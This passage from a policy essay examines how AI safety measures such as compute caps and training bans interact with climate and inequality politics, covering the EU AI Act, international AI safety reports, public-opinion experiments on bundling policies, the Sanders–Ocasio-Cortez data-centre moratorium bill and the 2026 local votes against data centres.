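The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes allowances for computation that companies can buy and sell. Efficient firms would earn money from their spare allowances, which would help small companies and reduce emissions. But suppose 20 firms each have an allowance of 10²³ FLOP. If one firm buys the other 19 allowances, it can train a model using twice as much computation as Scher and colleagues would permit, although total computation hasn't changed. A tradable cap therefore needs a separate limit on each training run.

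*AI Cap-and-Trade* also aims to reward efficiency, but Scher and colleagues would ban some of the research that produces it, because better algorithms weaken their cap. A government that wanted both caps could encourage better cooling and cleaner power while restricting research on more powerful training methods. This distinction would be harder to make for chips, which serve both purposes.

Even safety researchers disagree about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and only four give thresholds. Their bans on training start at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a limit on training may become less effective because developers can now improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

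Wiesner and colleagues come closest to a joint design by suggesting a fixed energy budget for an AI's attempts to improve itself. To make this a safety measure, regulators would have to base the budget on what is dangerous, which they can't learn from the electricity grid.

Some ecological writers would also ration compute between uses. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) proposes that local limits on energy and water should decide how much computing a place can support, and that data centres should then prioritise the more necessary tasks. Wiesner and colleagues would put cancer research ahead of holiday planning. A safety regulator might worry more about the cancer research, since a model that can design a drug may also help someone design a pathogen.

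### What the law and official reports include

The European Union's AI Act already mentions the environment, but its environmental duties are light. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a project that turns the Act into technical tests, lists the main provisions. Developers of general-purpose models must document the compute used for training and the known or estimated energy consumption. Standards bodies must write guidance on saving energy, and voluntary codes can cover environmental sustainability. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) notes that providers of high-risk systems don't have to monitor the environmental impact of development, though a future revision could change that.

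Le Goff (2026), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, finds that the Act's documentation rules largely miss the energy that models use after training, which is often a large part of the total. Under other EU laws, officials assess a new data centre's effects at its own site, but not the combined effect of all the data centres in a region. Le Goff wants AI laws everywhere to require figures for carbon, water and materials, and wants local people to have a say in decisions about data centres.

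Businesses can't always obtain these figures themselves. *VERA* (2026), a tool for checking AI systems against the Act, points out that a company that downloads a model may have no way to observe how much energy the model's developer used. *VERA* instead measures the energy of its own test runs. These measurements are accurate but give the company little information about the model's whole footprint.

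The EU AI Act has stricter duties for the most capable models if they pose "systemic risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that climate damage should count as such a risk, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and the effects reach every member state. If regulators accepted this, the same companies would have to assess and reduce climate damage along with the other systemic risks of their models. But a model's size is a poor guide to its total emissions, since a small model with a billion users can use more energy than a large one with a thousand.

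The Act treats inequality mainly as discrimination. It regulates AI used to choose job applicants, grade students or decide who gets credit. It doesn't deal with how AI divides income between workers and owners, or between countries.

The main international assessment of AI safety has moved away from a joint framing. Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Both the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covered environmental harm and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. The 2026 edition narrowed its subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities.

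| Subject | Interim report, 2024 | First full report, 2025 | Second report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gap between countries in AI development | Own section | Own section | No section of its own |
| Environment | Own section | Own section | Left out |

Bengio explains that a narrower report can examine the most uncertain risks rigorously and complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. The narrower scope therefore reflects a division of labour, not a finding that environmental harm is small. But two panels can each do good work and still miss how one danger affects the other. Governments could fix this cheaply by asking both panels for a shared chapter on these interactions.

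### Where the aims conflict

A pause on more powerful AI could delay discoveries that would help the climate. Falk and Gaffney cite an estimate that AI in power, transport and food could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. If a pause delayed cuts of 5.4 billion tonnes a year by ten years, the world would emit an extra 54 billion tonnes, slightly less than it emitted in 2023, and would warm by roughly an extra 0.02°C.

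The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, and the IEA's lower estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes depends only on existing uses. The loss would be much larger if a future AI would have found, say, a very cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but nobody can sensibly estimate that.

Building clean power can conflict with AI safety. Long waits for grid connections currently slow AI companies down, so a government that builds solar farms and power lines quickly may also speed up AI. But refusing to build them would be bad safety policy. Companies would burn more gas on site, everyone else would wait longer for clean electricity, and a single dangerous training run needs too little power for the shortage to prevent it. A government could instead build the solar farms and power lines, and require safety inspections before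 connecting a large data centre.

Wide access to AI reduces inequality but makes misuse easier. Gaffney and colleagues want more open-source tools and more investment outside the richest countries. Open-sourcing a model that forecasts floods or advises farmers on fertiliser has clear benefits and almost no risks. Open-sourcing a general model that could help someone make a biological weapon is riskier, because its developer can't recall it once people have downloaded it.

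Safety and equality also conflict over who makes the decisions. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of their agreement at first, since those countries lead in AI and a small council can act quickly. They admit that their plan creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, but think the present course creates more. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a blog post that gives its author's view, calls instead for a United Nations convention that would also share AI's benefits fairly. A convention would give countries such as Kenya and Bolivia a say, but nearly 200 governments would take longer to agree and could find it harder to update the rules as the technology changed.

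### Measures that serve several aims

Some policies would help with more than one danger and could be adopted under the current economic system. Some of them would need more political support than others.

| Measure | AI safety | Ecological limits | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meters and a public register for large data centres | Help inspectors find hidden clusters of chips | Show energy and water use | Show local people what a project costs them |
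| Smaller, specialised models where they are good enough | Fewer general systems that act on their own | Less energy per task | Cheaper for poorer users |
| A tax on large-scale computing, paid out to citizens | Makes the race more expensive | Discourages wasteful use | Shares the income from AI |
| Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Expose concealed accidents | Expose false emissions figures | Expose abuse of workers |
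| A verified halt to larger training runs | Delays superintelligence | May reduce construction | May slow job losses |

The register is probably the easiest place to start, because ecological writers and safety researchers have asked for much of the same information. Scher and colleagues list power consumption as one way to locate chips, and Falk and Gaffney want companies to publish their electricity use for each region. Some details would have to stay confidential, since a full map of the world's AI chips would help saboteurs. Safety inspectors would also still need to enter buildings, because electricity meters don't show what the chips are doing.

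A computing tax could raise a lot of money for citizens and cut wasteful use, but it may do little to delay the most dangerous project, because a company that expects trillions of dollars from AGI will pay almost any tax on a training run. The rebound effect could cancel the energy savings from smaller models. The halt would do most for safety, but its ecological benefit is uncertain because companies could keep building data centres to run the models they already have. A government that adopted any of these measures for all three reasons would therefore need to check each result separately.

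## Whether combined campaigns win or lose support

A government can adopt any of these measures only if enough voters and legislators want it. A campaign that combines AI safety with climate and inequality might attract people who care about any one of the three, or put off people who dislike one of them. Even if the dangers share a cause, campaigners could lose votes by saying so.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

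Critics such as Richards and O'Sullivan fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments during 2024. Two were in the United States, and the third was split between the United States and Britain.

Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. The table compares the first group with the control group.

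| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Whether AI could cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely present harms are (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious present harms would be (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, and after a correction for the number of tests, only +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 are clearly more than chance. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 points in the last row, was borderline and didn't reappear in the third experiment. That experiment was the largest, and its results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

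People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a senator with time for one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, says the experiments are evidence against this kind of distraction in individuals, but that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention is an open question. Participants also read only a few headlines, once, which only weakly resembles years of news coverage.

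A blog post from the AI safety side, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, cites the experiments as evidence that concern about one AI danger generally doesn't reduce concern about others. But participants also consistently thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, which is bad news for people who campaign on extinction.

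Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about job losses, damaged relationships and mental health problems mobilise the public better than warnings about extinction. They work for organisations with an interest in AI campaigning. A campaign also needs more than public concern, because someone alarmed about jobs may support retraining for workers but have no opinion about limits on training AI models.

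### What happens when climate policy comes with social policy

Climate campaigners have tried to widen their support by adding jobs, housing and health care to their demands, as in the proposed Green New Deal. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested this strategy on 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019. In the main experiment, each person saw three pairs of climate packages and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomized the contents of the packages so they could estimate how much each item changed the chance that people would choose a package.

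| Item in the package | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 |
| Affordable housing | +11 |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 |
| Free college tuition | +8 |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 |
| Household energy costs up by $35 a month, not $10 | −12 |
| Household energy costs up by $55 a month, not $10 | −21 |

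A job guarantee raised support for a package by about as much as an extra $25 a month on energy bills lowered it. Health insurance and free college made Republicans less likely to choose a package, while affordable housing and the minimum wage had little effect on their choices. Some of the social policies raised support especially strongly among Black and Hispanic Americans.

Participants had to choose one package from each pair, so the experiment measured which package they preferred, not whether they supported either. Someone who opposes carbon taxes may prefer a tax with a job guarantee to one without, but still vote against both.

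For *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (2024), Marshall, Anderson and colleagues recruited 2,521 American adults in 2021, half of them liberal and half conservative. One group rated four climate policies alone, including a carbon tax and a requirement for mostly carbon-free electricity. Four other groups rated the same policies with something added. All ratings ran from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

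| Addition | Change in overall support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.27 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.13 |

No addition raised support. The social justice measures included a commission to monitor effects on women and racial minorities, and a share of contracts for businesses they own. These measures cut support among most conservatives by about 0.09 without raising it among liberals. Pausing regulation lost support among liberals without gaining any among conservatives, so it narrowed the gap between the two sides only by making the policies less popular.

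The four possible answers are a third of a point apart, so a fall of 0.05 would result if about one person in seven moved from "slightly support" to "slightly oppose".

The results of the two experiments differ less than their titles suggest. Economic measures increased support in the first and did not detectably reduce it in the second, so a campaign that adds jobs or income support probably risks losing little support. Measures that mention race or gender look riskier, at least among American conservatives. Some of the difference between the results could arise because Bergquist and colleagues included costs and party sponsors, while Marshall and colleagues did not.

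### How far this applies to AI

Neither experiment included AI, which divides Americans differently. Climate policy already appeals mainly to liberals, so adding progressive causes to it risks losing fewer conservative supporters. But about six in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, want to limit the number of new data centres, the Associated Press reports in *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). Conservatives may even start out warier of AI than liberals, as *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found in a series of studies, the first with 400 online participants.

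A campaign on AI has more to lose from adding other causes if it has support from both liberals and conservatives. Suppose 60% of each group supports safety inspections at AI companies, and adding a climate target raises support to 65% among liberals but cuts it to 50% among conservatives. If the groups are equal in size, overall support falls only to 57.5%. But the proposal no longer has a majority among conservatives, which matters in the US Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes.

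Voters might accept job protection in an AI law more readily than they accepted some additions to climate policy, such as free college tuition, because job protection is clearly connected to AI while tuition has little to do with carbon. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the same AI safety law alone, with job protection, and with limits on energy use.

### The Sanders moratorium

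The most complete joint framing in American politics is a bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions:

- The federal government reviews AI products before their release, to ensure that they don't threaten workers' wellbeing, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
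- Workers share the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Local communities can reject a data centre, and those that go ahead create union jobs and receive no subsidies.

Sanders argues for the bill mainly by quoting AI executives and scientists on jobs and catastrophe, including Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". Water isn't among these opening reasons, but the bill would require the government to publish each data centre's water use, energy use, emissions and wages. To stop companies from moving abroad, it would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

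Even if Congress passed an excellent safety law, construction would still have to wait for laws on wages, electricity and the climate. A senator who wanted only the safety review would have to support the rest too.

The bill would also do less for safety than a ban on dangerous training. Companies could keep training more capable models in their existing data centres. The review would come just before release, but an AI system can do harm during training or testing.

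When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill in March 2026, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. In June, Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. The March announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), listed "the future of humanity" among the things at stake. In the June announcement, Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the same list ends with "long-term economic and social stability". She still spoke of "existential harm", so the change may mean little, but it shows how easily concern about extinction can become less prominent in a broad campaign.

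Sanders also quotes a statement with a much narrower demand, in which Hinton, Bengio and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden. They could sign together because the statement contains nothing about taxes, unions or the climate. But signing a statement takes very little effort, and the signatories might have divided over a bill that specified who would enforce the ban.

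### What voters decided in November 2026

Local opponents of data centres have won far more votes than the moratorium's sponsors. In the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on about 45 local measures. By the next morning 33 restrictions had passed and six more were ahead, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Only Harwood, North Dakota, had rejected one. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio approved outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote.

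Voters gave mostly local reasons. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, heard about electricity bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Activists there also describe data centres' pollution as environmental racism, because companies often build them in Black neighbourhoods. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), from the conservative-leaning Fox Business, cites similar practical concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI's expansion, but does not frame the issue as environmental racism.

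People who disagree about race and climate could therefore vote for the same restriction. This supports the idea that a shared remedy can attract a coalition, but these campaigns didn't need agreement on what was wrong. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking about loss of control.

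These victories have so far had little effect on construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts should start operating by 2027. The delayed capacity equals about 6% of that.

Resistance to very large sites could also push companies towards small ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. A training run at the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would need about as much electricity as a 20-megawatt site uses in two days. Safety inspectors would find many small sites harder to watch than a few very large ones.

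### How Congress split the opposition

A month after the elections, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate approved it 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176, and it went to President Trump, who supported it. The act speeds up permits for power lines, wind and solar farms, pipelines and data centres, partly by narrowing environmental reviews. It also directs federal regulators to make data centres that need more than 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of supplying their power, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026).

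BAAJA is itself a bundle of policies, but its drafters designed it to win over legislators and industries. Labour unions, clean-energy companies and fossil fuel groups backed it, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*). Marshall and colleagues note that legislators often combine policies to gain one another's votes, which can work even when the combination doesn't please the public.

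The energy permitting bill divided politicians who care about the climate. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator widely seen as a climate champion, supported it because he expected it to cut emissions by billions of tonnes. His colleague Ed Markey called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). Forty-six House Democrats voted for the bill and 165 voted against it.

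This gives people worried about extinction reason to be cautious about allies who oppose data centres on other grounds. Whitehouse had good reasons for his vote if he most wanted clean power, but faster construction would also give AI companies more computing power. Each objection to a data centre has its own remedy, and most of these remedies do not reduce the danger from advanced AI.

| Why someone opposes a data centre | What might satisfy them | Effect on the risk of losing control |
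|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | The company pays for its own power | Almost none |
| Pollution or carbon emissions | Clean power | Almost none, or more risk if it speeds construction |
| Water shortages | A different cooling system or site | Almost none |
| No local say | A local vote | A delay, or a move elsewhere |
| Job losses | Job protection and a share of the income | Small, unless it slows adoption |
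| Loss of control over AI | Enforced limits on dangerous development | Direct |

### Whether AI safety advocates should join

AI safety advocates have lacked large numbers of voters with power over a physical part of the AI industry, and the opposition to data centres offers them such voters. A town council can refuse a building permit without waiting for an international treaty. Local campaigns won in November although companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the projects.

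Joining could also tie AI safety to one party. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are two of the best-known figures on the American left, and a Republican who would support safety inspections may not want to support their bill. Avoiding them wouldn't guarantee that the issue stayed neutral, because parties can fight over an issue even when voters broadly agree on it. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, as the "face of data centers" and won. Husted had tried to respond with a bill on electricity costs, which passed the House by 417 to 3. Senate Democrats blocked it, partly because they thought it was too weak and partly because it might have helped him.

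Combined campaigns can also lose support by repeating weak factual claims. The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) implies ten statewide bans, but the article describes local measures, only some of them bans, and the industry won the one in North Dakota. Claims about data centers' water use also need care, because the strain is mostly local. Safety advocates already ask the public to believe in a danger that nobody can yet observe, and if they repeat claims that are easily disproved, they give people a reason to doubt their other claims.

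An advocate for AI safety can work with environmentalists on shared goals without merging the two campaigns. She could join people who want cleaner air in supporting a public register of data centres, and ask for it to list the number of chips at each centre as well as its water and electricity use. She could campaign separately for limits on dangerous AI training, alongside conservatives who would never sign a climate petition. That campaign would continue even if a power company later satisfied her clean-air allies by building a solar farm.
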